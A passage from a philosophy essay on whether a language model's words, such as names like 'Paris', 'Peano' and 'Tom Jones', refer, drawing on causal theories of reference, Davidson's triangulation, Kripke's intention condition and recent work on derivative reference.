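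Devitt and Sterelny's solution combines a causal theory with a little descriptivism. The person who introduces the name must be in causal contact with a sample and think of it under a suitable description, such as "animal species". This rules out the animal's spines, its shape and the larger groups it belongs to as what the name refers to. The description also explains why some attempts to name things fail. Chemists once introduced "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and the word refers to nothing because no such substance exists.

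*Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) describes some problems with this solution. If naming cats requires the description "animal species", those words must already have a referent, and fixing that referent would seem to require yet another description. Children usually learn "dog" before "animal", which suggests that people can name kinds without knowing what larger groups they belong to. People can also be badly wrong about what they are naming. Medieval scholars were mistaken about the nature of magnets, but they were still talking about magnets. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are demons, not that there are no cats.

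Reinikainen proposes a purely causal alternative, in which a new word refers to the kind whose underlying property explains the vast majority of what the namer perceives. An underlying property is one that explains most of a thing's other properties. The molecular structure of water explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why so many things dissolve in it. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers and its hunting, but its whiskers don't explain why it is a cat. On this proposal, "cat" refers to cats rather than to mammals because being a cat explains nearly all of what people notice about the animal, while being a mammal explains only some of it.

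This proposal answers Ostertag's question by identifying a causal difference between H2O and oxygen, one that nobody in 1750 needed to know about. The way oxygen and hydrogen are joined explains why the stuff in a glass of water is liquid at room temperature and freezes at zero degrees. The presence of oxygen doesn't explain either fact, even though there is oxygen in every glass of water.

The proposal is less convincing for cats. If the first cat somebody names is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains more of what they see than being a cat does, including the blue eyes and dark ears. By Reinikainen's reasoning, the word should then refer only to Siamese cats. A namer who has seen several different cats avoids this result, so the proposal may work better if naming is gradual and involves many samples. Reinikainen also admits that the proposal doesn't explain why the word refers to cats and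 not to temporary stages of cats, and he doesn't extend it to highly theoretical words such as "electron".

### Fixing reference and borrowing it

A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that all this concerns giving a word its first referent, which a language model never has to do. The qua problem is about how people fix a word's reference when they name a sample and probably also, according to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), when they later apply the word to more samples. People who only pick up the word from others don't face it. Putnam borrowed "elm" from people who could recognize elms, and he didn't have to work out whether they had named a species, a genus or a type of leaf.

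If this is right, the oxygen problem isn't specific to language models. Luke has presumably done nothing except learn English to make his word "water" refer to H2O rather than oxygen. If the problem has no solution, his word has no determinate referent either. Any solution lies in what other people did, and the model's training text comes from those people. Devitt later wrote that he didn't think the qua problem was at bottom a philosophical one, though it may be one for psychology.

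The reply is sound but incomplete, because borrowing a name involves a selection problem too. The immediate cause of Luke's "Peano" is a line of print, so something must make his word refer to the man and not to the print, the article or its writer. If Luke intends, as Kripke requires, to use the name for the man it refers to in the article, that intention makes his word refer to Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that externalism doesn't by itself remove the need for such an intention, since people can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature.

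A model may or may not have anything that plays this role. If it doesn't, the reply doesn't show that Luke and the model are in the same position. Both rely on others to distinguish water from oxygen, but only Luke would have something that makes his word refer to a thing beyond the text where he found it.

### Triangulation

Davidson answers the question of how far back in the chain to look. He considers a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We naturally say the dog is responding to the bell, but it would respond the same way if something else made the air near its ears vibrate as the bell does, or if someone stimulated the right nerves directly. The nearest cause seems to be the best candidate for what the dog responds to, because it produces the response every time, while the bell does so only if nothing interferes. The same is true of a child learning to say "table" when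 there is a table in the room.

Davidson's solution is to bring in a second creature. We group the ringings of bells together because they seem alike to us, and we also find the dog's responses alike. We couldn't easily observe the patterns of vibration or nerve activity, or say what they have in common except that bells produce them. With the child there are three similarities: the child finds tables alike, the adult finds tables alike, and the adult finds the child's utterances alike. If we draw one line from the child towards the cause of its response and another from the adult towards the cause of theirs, the lines meet at the table. Davidson called this triangulation, after the way surveyors find an object's distance by sighting it from two places, since a sighting from one place gives only its direction.

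Davidson holds that without a second creature there would be no fact about which cause the first was responding to. He thinks triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient, because animals that don't think also respond to one another and to things around them. To have thoughts about a table, two creatures must also be able to communicate and must know that they share a world.

This is a plausible account of how adults and children come to talk about tables rather than light on their retinas. The claim that a second creature is strictly necessary is less plausible. A solitary animal that learns to find a fruit by sight, smell and touch seems to be responding to the fruit, since that is what the different signals have in common. Davidson would say that we, not the animal, group the signals this way, but the animal's behavior groups them too.

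Triangulation also helps with Ostertag's two questions. Similarity of response rules out oxygen, because people treat one glass of water much like another and don't treat either one like a cylinder of oxygen. They would have treated XYZ like water, but history rules it out because there was none around to cause their responses. Neither similarity nor history is enough alone, which may be why Ostertag could make a theory that mentions only history look so inadequate.

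### A speaker without the right history

Davidson (1990), in *Turing's Test*, applied these ideas to computers. In his simplified version of the test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a single object and decides whether it thinks. The object's grammar is good, its answers fit the questions, and it seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson agrees that this can't all be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought may be that of a programmer who connected the words to things and gave the object only rules that connect words to each other.

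In that case, Davidson says, the interrogator is right to take the words as having a meaning, although "the object doesn't mean anything". This is close to the distinction between semantic reference and speaker's reference. A sceptical conclusion about the computer therefore doesn't automatically apply to its words, so Davidson supports the sceptics less than he might seem to. The people who wrote a language model's training text had already connected words to things, even though the model's developers don't enter those connections by hand.

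Davidson thinks the interrogator can find out whether the object itself means anything only by watching it respond to things they can both observe. Even that might not be enough. Suppose the object has a camera and a program that makes it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. Davidson compares it to a person who has only met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. When this person first sees a dog and says "dog", they are mistaken, because their word applies to cogs. The object has had no experience of dogs, so Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by the word.

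Davidson had pushed the point further in a 1987 essay on self-knowledge. He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word from houses or from people who talk about them.

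Many people find this hard to believe of somebody who would answer any question exactly as Davidson would. Davidson softens the claim by adding that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history. He also has no objection to machines as such. If he learned that his best friend was made of silicon, he would still consider his friend a person and conclude that people can be made of silicon.

*Davidson on Turing* (2005) accepts that a causal connection to an object can be part of someone's concept of it, but denies that a thing must be causally embedded in its environment to be rational. Chalmers's pure thinker, which proves theorems about prime numbers without any senses, supports this point. But the point has little bearing on names of cities, because almost everyone agrees that those require some connection to the city.

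A text-only model differs from Swampman in the respect that matters most to Davidson. Swampman formed by chance, whereas the model can produce "house" only because people have lived in houses and written about them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* points out that the true counterpart of Swampman would be a copy of the model that formed by accident. Davidson allows that people learn many words at second hand, so someone who has read about guanacos but never seen one can still have beliefs about them. But he insists that such words depend on others that the person learned from direct contact with things. Unlike an ordinary speaker, a text-only model learned none of its words that way. It therefore fails Davidson's requirement completely if the requirement applies to each speaker, though English already meets it if a language as a whole can.

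Davidson applied triangulation to speakers, and he had little sympathy for deference. He once believed that only joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis, and he denied that his use of "arthritis" had expressed the same belief as a better-informed friend's. So Mandelkern and Linzen can't just add triangulation to their view and claim his support. They can use it to explain how a community's words first came to refer, while disagreeing with him about what it takes to borrow those words.

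### Does "Paris" answer to the city or to earlier text?

When a text-only model outputs "Paris is on the Seine", the causes include both the city and a large amount of writing about it, and the writing is much closer in the causal chain. Pretraining compares the model's predictions only with text, so the output seems to depend on the text rather than the city. If Paris built a new bridge and nobody mentioned it, no such model would learn of it. If thousands of people wrote about a bridge that didn't exist, a model trained on their texts might well describe it.

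*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a related reason for caution. Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon is a fact about the real world, while Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about the imaginary world of Tolkien's novels. When we ask a model about either one, we are really asking which words are likely to come next. A child, by contrast, learns language from people who share its world.

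But much human reference does no better on this test. A newly discovered letter or a good forgery could change what historians write about Cicero, while Cicero himself no longer can. Their word "Cicero" still refers to the man and not to letters. So a speaker's words do not always refer to the cause they follow most closely. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss the sentence "John is in Paris". They say that what "Paris" is about depends on the name's history of use, and that we cannot discover it by examining the speaker alone or how a system processes the symbol.

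Mistakes are also a reason to think that "Paris" refers to the city rather than to earlier text. Suppose a false belief about Paris is so common that the model repeats it. The output correctly predicts what people write, but we would ordinarily judge it as a statement about Paris and call it false. If "Paris" stood for a body of earlier text, it would be hard to say what the mistake was. A sceptic can answer that the output is false only once a reader has interpreted it, as with the ants' trail. But that answer implies that the model's word refers to nothing, not that it refers to earlier text.

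Letters, guidebooks and railway timetables by people who never read one another agree about Paris because the city affected all of their authors. Tracing the causes back from each text leads to the city, in a way that resembles triangulation. For the Shire, it leads to Tolkien's books. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly describes language as carrying traces of people's earlier dealings with the world, though it adds that any reference in a model would have to be derivative. Finding the common cause settles what the authors' words refer to, but it settles what the model's word refers to only if the model is using the authors' word, or if some other answer to the selection problem applies, such as the proposal that training itself picks out the relevant cause.

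The city is therefore a much better candidate than earlier text for what the model's "Paris" refers to, and the serious alternative is that the word refers to nothing.

A human user who exchanges messages with a chatbot does not complete Davidson's triangle, because the triangle also requires each of them to respond independently to the same object. Suppose a user standing outside a museum in Paris writes that it is closed, and the chatbot suggests another one nearby. The closed museum has affected the chatbot's reply, but only through the user's message. The user can correct the chatbot and interpret what it produces, but cannot give it an independent response to the museum.

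People also rely on messages like this. A friend in Tokyo who got the same message would understand it and could talk about the closed museum without any direct connection to it. Davidson would say that the friend can do this because they have already learned words such as "closed" and "building" around other people and real buildings. A chatbot with a camera pointed at the museum would have its own direct connection to it, and the user could then check whether they were both responding to the same thing. Davidson would still want to know how the chatbot had come to produce the word "museum" when it saw one.

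## Whether passing on a name requires an intention

Kripke requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. He says he would fail this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to use it for his pet aardvark. His use of the name would have a causal history leading back to the emperor, but it would refer to the aardvark.

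An account of how names are passed on has to distinguish continuing to use a name from reusing its sound for something new, and Kripke's account does this by the speaker's intention. A text-only model may have no intentions. If it has none, and Kripke's condition applies to models unchanged, then its word "Napoleon" doesn't refer to Napoleon, even if the word's history traces back to him.

### What the condition could mean

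Koch distinguishes several readings of Kripke's condition. It might require a positive intention to use the name as others do, or only the absence of an intention to use it differently. It might apply only when the speaker learns the name, or every time the speaker uses it. A positive intention could be strong, where the speaker has a particular person in mind and intends to refer to them, or weak, where the speaker intends to refer to whoever others use the name for.

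Koch rejects the strong version altogether, because on Kripke's account speakers don't need to know whom they are talking about. For later uses he rejects the weak version too, since people mostly use names automatically. Someone who mentions Obama over lunch probably wants to tell the others something about him, but doesn't also form an intention to use "Obama" as other people do. Koch thinks it is enough that they don't intend to use the name differently.

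Hearing a name and later making the same sound isn't enough to put someone in the chain, so Koch accepts that learning a name requires something to connect the new speaker's future uses with other people's past ones. He thinks the weak positive intention plausibly does this in humans.

Kipper and Soysal object that if the condition applied only when a speaker learns a word from others, the speaker could not later change what they mean by it. Koch answers that a later intention to use the name differently does change its reference, as when someone who has used "Napoleon" for the emperor for years gives the name to a pet aardvark.

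Green thinks Koch has overlooked implicit intentions, such as those that guide walking and eating. If we asked a speaker who kept mentioning Obama whether she meant anyone by the name, she would presumably say yes. If she said she didn't intend to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had been talking about the former president, even though she meets Koch's condition for later uses. Green is probably right that we would have this doubt. But we might have it because the speaker's answer suggests that she had been doing something else with the name, such as testing a microphone, rather than because every use of a name needs its own intention.

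### Madagascar

In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a case in which a speaker means to preserve a name's reference and fails. As Evans tells it, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors told him and applied the name to the island. He thought he was following local usage, so he seems to have met Kripke's condition, but the name now refers to the island.

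Kripke replied that a present intention to refer to a particular thing, here the island, can override the original intention to preserve the reference. He also thought the social character of names helped explain the change, because so many people have now used "Madagascar" for the island that their usage outweighs the older connection. Green gives a similar example. "Beg the question" used to mean only assuming something that is in dispute, and it took many speakers misusing it for "raise the question" to add that second meaning.

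The Madagascar case shows that an intention to preserve reference doesn't guarantee that reference stays the same, but it doesn't show that the intention is unnecessary. A model trained on modern text learned the name long after its reference changed, so if the model's word "Madagascar" refers to anything, it refers to the island.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, even if some of it is false. Evans was thinking of information that people hold as beliefs, but Koch points out that a notebook or a computer can store the same information. Koch suggests that a model's information could consist of data about which words tend to occur around the name. The name in the model's output would then refer to the dominant source of the information that the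 writers of the training text associated with it.

This proposal doesn't include an intention to preserve reference, which makes it attractive as an account of models. A sceptic will object that data about the neighbors of the word "Madagascar" is information about a word, not about an island. Koch presents the proposal only as a rough sketch and doesn't discuss that objection.

### An intention that a machine might have

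Models might be able to meet Kripke's condition if the intention it requires is modest enough. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the condition from a thin one. On the thick version, speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their main beliefs about the referent. Luke is a counterexample, because his main belief about Peano fits Gödel, yet he still uses the name to refer to Peano. On the thin version, speakers must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in their speech community determines.

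Even the thin version would be too demanding if it required people to think about reference or speech communities, since small children can refer to things without doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider a more modest requirement, that speakers implicitly represent themselves as part of a community and intend to conform to its usage. Luke meets this requirement and the ants don't, but it is much harder to tell whether models do.

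Models might have intentions in the sense in which people readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. A model may also learn to represent what writers are trying to communicate, because this helps it predict what they will write. But this is weaker evidence of intention than it may seem, since a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions without sharing them. Intending might also require consciousness, goals of one's own or an ability to represent oneself, and models may lack all of these. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

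Fintan Mallory, who argues that treating chatbots' texts as meaningful is a useful fiction, denies that their words refer. In a sentence quoted by Koch, he says that whatever causal chain connects a chatbot's output with its training text is "not secured by intentional repetitions on the part of the machine". Koch accepts this for the sake of argument, since he assumes throughout that models have no mental states. But the lack of intentional repetition counts against reference only if nothing else can secure the chain.

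### Design in place of intention

Koch thinks a language model's design secures the continuity between earlier and later uses of a word that an intention secures in humans. Kripke introduced the intention condition to exclude cases like the aardvark, in which a speaker knowingly departs from established usage. People are free to do this, so their intentions matter. Developers, however, build language models to use words as the training text uses them. Koch adds that this is a contingent fact about current models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

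Green disputes Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models represent words as positions in a space, which they compute from statistics about a large body of text, and people don't appear to learn words that way. People can also do things with words that a text-only model can't, such as looking at a beach ball and describing it as red. On Koch's own assumptions, a model probably can't apologize or give a warning either.

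In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that somebody who couldn't apologize or issue warnings could still refer to people by name. The reply seems convincing, since a blind person can refer to the Moon, and the point of Kripke's account was that speakers can refer to things they can't recognize.

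Training also doesn't exclude aardvark cases. It makes a model good at continuing text, and people sometimes use old names for new things. A user can tell a chatbot that their aardvark is called Napoleon and ask for a birthday poem. If "Napoleon" in the poem refers to anything, it refers to the aardvark. The user did the naming, though, and the chatbot followed the user's usage instead of the usual one. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a message, with a reference that lasts only for that conversation. So his claim needs a small correction. A model's design tends to make it follow the usage established by the preceding text, which is often but not always the most common usage in the training data.

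### Does training use the texts as texts?

Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks Koch misunderstands training. According to Wheeler, the posts and articles a model is trained on only supply data about how probable sequences of words are. What Kant and A. J. Ayer meant by their sentences would make no difference to a count of how often "and" occurs in the average philosophy book. Wheeler thinks training likewise ignores what writers were referring to, so a model can't join the chains that their names belong to.

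The comparison overlooks that counting produces a number, which nobody would expect to refer to what Kant was writing about, whereas training produces a system that outputs "Peano" in the kinds of places where people would have written "Peano". A photocopier treats a page as nothing but a pattern of light and dark, yet the names on the copy still refer. So a process can pass on the reference of words even if what they refer to plays no part in the process. Wheeler would need to show that a model's way of reproducing words is too unlike copying for the words to keep their reference.

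Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works. These are weak evidence because, according to ChatGPT's answers, they summarize public documents rather than report what it found by looking inside itself. In one exchange Wheeler reprints, ChatGPT's answer also describes the vector for "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from the community's use of the name, which sounds more like Koch's view than Wheeler's.

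Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's outputs can be true or false because of what its designers meant it to do. He and his son, who are both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them and not the other, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. The general purposes of the bank's employees, its programmer and its customers are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat can display a truth without intending anything, because people designed it to display the temperature. Wheeler says that developers designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and that they succeeded.

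This seems a plausible account of why a chatbot's answer counts as a statement. It fits fine-tuned models best, since models are pretrained to predict text whether or not it is true. But it doesn't explain why "Peano" refers to one mathematician and not another. Each Samuel filled in a form, and the bank's computer records which message goes with which form. No similar record links a model's "Peano" to a particular man, and having the purpose of giving true answers doesn't create one.

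Wheeler suggests that models treat names much as John Searle thought people do, as standing for whoever fits a large collection of descriptions. That is a form of descriptivism, so it faces Kripke's objections. On Wheeler's view, in the Schmidt case, "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be false in the books but true when a model repeated it, which is hard to believe. His view might do better if he also accepted Koch's chains. The designers' purposes could then explain why the output is a use of language, and the history of each name could explain whom it refers to.

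### Austin's "as belonging to"

Green hopes to avoid these difficulties by appealing to phatic acts, in which a speaker utters words as words of a particular language. Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. In Austin's definition, the speaker must utter words from a vocabulary "as belonging to" it. If an English speaker's cough happens to sound exactly like "go", the speaker hasn't uttered the word.

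Koch also borrows a case from Searle. Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War, who tries to pass as a German by reciting a line of German verse he doesn't understand. The soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends the sounds to count as a sentence of German. Koch concludes that if models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts, so Green's argument is no less controversial than his own.

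Koch's objection is surprising because he has just argued that a model's design can replace the intention in Kripke's condition. Green could say the same about the intention in Austin's condition. Developers build models to produce English sentences as English sentences, and no such design explains a cough. We would need a reason why design can replace one intention but not the other.

Koch's other objection is better. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, someone has that name. His word doesn't refer to that person, although he is a competent speaker of English and uses it grammatically as a name. Green could answer that Koch isn't uttering it as a word of any existing vocabulary, but the natural explanation for this is that he didn't get the name from anyone who used it for that person.

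### Giving up the condition

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to require an intention, and that looking for a substitute for one concedes too much. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that labels loan applicants as high risk or low risk. Nobody performed a naming ceremony with it, and it has no intention to use "high risk" as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever conclude that existing externalist theories include peculiarities of human beings that aren't essential to reference, and they recommend looking for a more abstract pattern that both humans and machines can fit. For SmartCredit, training on examples that people have labeled "high risk" and "low risk" could play the role that naming plays for humans.

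It is hard to know how abstract the pattern should be. Suppose someone in Oslo trains a network on photographs of ducks and emails a copy to Austin. The copy's outputs are presumably about ducks too. Now suppose someone adjusts the weights of a network that recognizes Pacific black ducks, using only a description of eider ducks' coloring. The new network usually identifies eiders correctly, but it has never been trained on them. Whether its outputs are about eiders depends on whether this way of altering a network preserves or changes reference, and no intention in the network can settle that. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to treat these systems.

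They do suggest preferring the theory that gives a system's interpreters the most knowledge. We can learn a lot about Peano from a reliable model if we take its "Peano" to refer to him, which would favor a theory on which it does. A sceptic can agree that this is a useful way to interpret the output and still deny that the word refers without an interpreter.

In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch reject Kripke's condition for humans too. They call it communal deference and regard it as a remnant of descriptivism, because it also makes reference depend on what is in the speaker's head. They think it faces the same kinds of counterexample, in which people refer despite being ignorant or mistaken.

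Cappelen and Deutsch develop this most fully against the related view that ordinary speakers must defer to experts. Someone who trusted religious gurus instead of doctors about arthritis would still refer to arthritis by "arthritis". Some of the leading experts might speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how they could determine the meaning of an English word they have never heard. They also note that Putnam, who is often credited with the view, never mentions deference. His division of linguistic labour doesn't imply that ordinary speakers must have any particular attitude to the experts.

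These cases count against requiring deference to experts, but they don't refute Kripke's weaker condition. The person who trusts gurus can still intend to use "arthritis" as other English speakers do. A better test would be a small child who thinks cities have names just as they have rivers, and who has never considered that a name depends on how people use it. The child can surely refer to Paris. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the child implicitly intends to conform to other people's use, while Cappelen and Deutsch could say that the child has no such intention and doesn't need one.

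It isn't clear how much they would disagree. If an implicit intention is just a stable tendency to go on using a word as others use it, models have something very similar, and Koch's appeal to design amounts to much the same thing. If it is more than that, someone has to explain how the extra part helps the child's words refer.

Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, names two sources of meaning. On a subjectivist view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a consumerist view, they get it from the language itself, whatever the speaker or writer believes or intends. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the consumerist kind. So a model's words would differ from a person's in an important way without being meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree, and they don't accept deference as a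 substitute for the intentions that models lack.

### Who is Tom Jones?

Even if a model can pass on a name without intending to, a shared name raises the further problem of which bearer it refers to. Suppose a model outputs "Tom Jones grew up in Wales". Tom Jones is the name of a Welsh singer, the American lyricist of the musical *The Fantasticks*, and the hero of a 1749 novel by Henry Fielding. The training text contains many passages about all three.

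The history of the name can't settle the matter alone, partly because the histories overlap. The singer, born Woodward, took his stage name from Fielding's hero by way of a popular film, so a causal chain leads from a fan's use of "Tom Jones" through the singer to the novel. The fan still refers to the singer, because someone gave him the old name as a new one, just as Kripke imagined doing with the aardvark. The intention that mattered here belonged to the people who renamed the singer, decades before anyone trained a language model on text containing the name.

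In a conversation, the user often settles which Tom Jones the answer is about. If the user asks whether Tom Jones ever performed in Las Vegas, meaning the singer, the chatbot's answer takes over the name from the question. This works even for people who don't appear in the training text. A user might say that a neighbor called Tom Jones has broken his leg, and ask for a message for a card. The "Tom" in the message refers to the neighbor, if it refers to anyone.

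When there is no user's question to show what an ambiguous word refers to, the surrounding text and the clusters of internal vectors can help, as they do with "kiwi". Mandelkern and Linzen add that researchers could look at the model's output probabilities, since the names of other birds should be more likely in the same position when "kiwi" refers to the bird. Similarly, the names of other singers should be more likely when "Tom Jones" refers to the singer.

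The clues can conflict. A model might output, "Tom Jones wrote the lyrics for *The Fantasticks*. He grew up in Wales and had a hit with 'It's Not Unusual'." The first sentence fits the lyricist, who came from Texas, and the second fits the singer. One interpretation is that "he" refers to the lyricist, so the second sentence is false. Another is that the model has merged the two men, and neither is the name's definite referent in this passage.

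On Green's view, a model's "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher in a passage about the doctrine of the four causes, and to the shipping magnate in a passage that mentions Jackie Onassis. Where nothing favors either man, Green accepts that there may be no fact about which one the name refers to, and says that people are sometimes ambiguous without noticing too. This seems acceptable. It would make the reference of some outputs indeterminate, but most passages contain enough to distinguish a singer from a lyricist with the same name.

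Someone who thinks that intentions determine reference can object that context is only evidence of what a speaker meant. A man who has talked about musicals all evening can say that Tom Jones is coming tomorrow and mean his plumber. The context misleads his listeners, but it doesn't change whom he is talking about. On this view, if a model doesn't mean anyone by a name, its context can't be evidence of whom it means.

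The best reply is that the model's internal state helps to produce the text. Suppose researchers moved the vector for "Tom Jones" from the singer's cluster to the lyricist's, and the model then wrote about Broadway instead of Las Vegas. That state would do much of what an intention does when a person refers to one of two men with the same name. It would select one of the name's existing uses, but the history of that use would still have to connect it to the man.

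## Copied words, new sentences and new names

A photocopied name still refers to whatever the original referred to, even though the photocopier intends nothing, and names in a language model's output might refer in the same way. This comparison is hard to extend to most of a model's output, which isn't a copy of any earlier text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that sentences nobody has written before can still get their meaning from the training text.

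Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald begin with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models, like libraries and printing presses, are a cultural technology for passing on what people have already worked out. They combine this idea with the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the resulting view bibliotechnism. They think this view can account for new sentences but has much more trouble with new names.

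### Basic and derivative reference

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word in a printed copy of the biography also refers to him, although nobody was thinking about Shakespeare when the press printed it. Lederman and Mahowald say the biographer's word has basic reference, meaning that an agent, something with beliefs, desires and intentions, produced it directly. The printed word has derivative reference, because it refers only because it comes from an earlier inscription that referred. By these definitions, if models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, their words can have only derivative reference.

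Derivative reference differs from borrowing a name. Luke borrowed "Peano" from an article, but his text message has basic reference because he is an agent, whereas a photocopy of the article has only derivative reference.

Copied names still refer even if nobody supervises the copying, for example when a page blows into a faulty photocopier that happens to be running. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that the outputs of language models mean nothing, accept that photocopies usually have meaning. In their view, this is because the machine preserves a text that already meant something. They point out that a photograph of the ants' trail would mean no more than the trail does.

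### From single words to sentences

Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models, an older and much simpler kind of language model. An n-gram model picks each word based on the *n* − 1 words before it and how often various words follow them in the training text. If *n* is 1,000, the preceding 999 words will almost always occur only once in the training text, so the model keeps copying the passage they come from. Its words refer and its sentences have meaning, just as they would on a photocopy.

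If *n* is 1, the model ignores the preceding words. Lederman and Mahowald picture it as repeatedly choosing a word at random from the training text and copying it. Each "Shakespeare" that it copies refers to the poet. Most of the output is gibberish, but very rarely the model will output "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They hold that this sentence means nothing, even if every word happened to come from the same original sentence. Each word has the right kind of history to refer, but the order of the words is an accident, as it would be if the wind had blown sand into the shape of a sentence.

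Someone could dispute this verdict by saying that English words in a grammatical order have their English meaning, however they came to be in that order. That view makes it even easier to show that a modern model's sentences have meaning, so Lederman and Mahowald are being cautious here.

With *n* = 2, the model looks at one preceding word. It might output "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "Shakespeare" has no direct effect on the choice of "plays":

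*P*(plays | Shakespeare wrote) = *P*(plays | wrote).

The model would be just as likely to complete "Gravity wrote" the same way. Lederman and Mahowald think its words refer and some of its short phrases may have meaning, but its longer sentences probably don't. In an earlier draft, they described such sentences as much more of a borderline case than those of the single-word model.

Next they imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name with another drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written or even thought this, but it is plainly false, so it must mean something. The name comes from one text and the rest from another. The new sentence differs from the single-word model's lucky sentence because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure of the original.

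### Sensitivity to what people can understand

Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence can have derivative meaning if its words come from meaningful uses and the process that combined them is causally sensitive to a suitable higher-level feature of the training text. They offer a rough test, which they don't regard as either necessary or sufficient. For a feature *P*, it asks two questions:

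1. If the training text had *P*, would the output reliably have *P*?
2. If the training text lacked *P*, would the output reliably lack *P*?

A process can pass this test even if it works on something much simpler than *P*. A photocopier responds to light and dark, but it produces words when the page has words on it and not otherwise. Similarly, a model that chose each letter based on the previous nine might reliably output real words. Lederman and Mahowald would take that as evidence that its output was sensitive to words, although it had learned only from letters. The same reasoning helps answer Baggio and Murphy's objection about tokens.

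They choose intelligibility as the feature they need. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. Being grammatical isn't enough, because a program that replaces the words of a sentence with others of the same grammatical type can produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", which is grammatical but makes no sense. False sentences are usually intelligible, so a model that invents facts can still produce meaningful sentences. Intelligibility alone doesn't give a string meaning, since words that the wind has traced in sand can also be intelligible.

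Modern language models seem to pass the test. Almost everything they output is intelligible, and they would output gibberish if they were trained on gibberish. So Lederman and Mahowald conclude that bibliotechnists can accept that modern models' sentences have meaning and that the familiar names in them refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that correlate with intelligibility. If the people who wrote the training text had written exactly the same strings in English\*, a language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings, training would have produced the same model and the model would have produced the same output.

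This seems right, but it doesn't show that the model fails the test. The imagined change alters what the training text means but leaves it just as intelligible, since speakers of English\* would understand both the text and the output. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English\*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't conclude from this kind of fact that photocopies lack meaning.

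They also argue that intelligibility is either too easy or too hard to achieve. If any possible language counts, intelligibility is trivial, because every string can be understood by the conventions of some possible language. If understanding instead requires the reader to arrive at what the producer meant, nobody can understand a model's output, because the model meant nothing. But Lederman and Mahowald are concerned with the conventions of English, not of every possible language. And someone who thinks a photocopy can have meaning without the photocopier meaning anything has no reason to accept the stricter notion of understanding.

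A more serious problem is that language models don't literally copy words. A real single-word model stores only how often each word occurs, although Lederman and Mahowald describe it as copying particular inscriptions. Modern models don't store inscriptions to copy from either. If the "racket" in the output wasn't copied from a particular inscription, something else must determine whether it is the word for a piece of sports equipment or the word for a noise.

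Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, suggest an alternative to copying. They think that which word a speaker has produced depends on which item the speaker's mental vocabulary supplied, not on which word the speaker intended. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz.

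Stone and Stojnić argue that training gives models something comparable to a mental vocabulary. Training pushes the internal vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging". Each resulting item traces back to many human uses of one word. This account fits modern models better than the comparison with copying, and it preserves the causal connection to human uses that Lederman and Mahowald need.

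### Marion Starlight

The account so far assumes that people have already used the words in a model's output. Lederman and Mahowald therefore look at cases of novel reference, in which a model makes up a name and seems to use it to refer to something. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, give that person an unrelated made-up name, and state true facts about them without ever revealing who they were.

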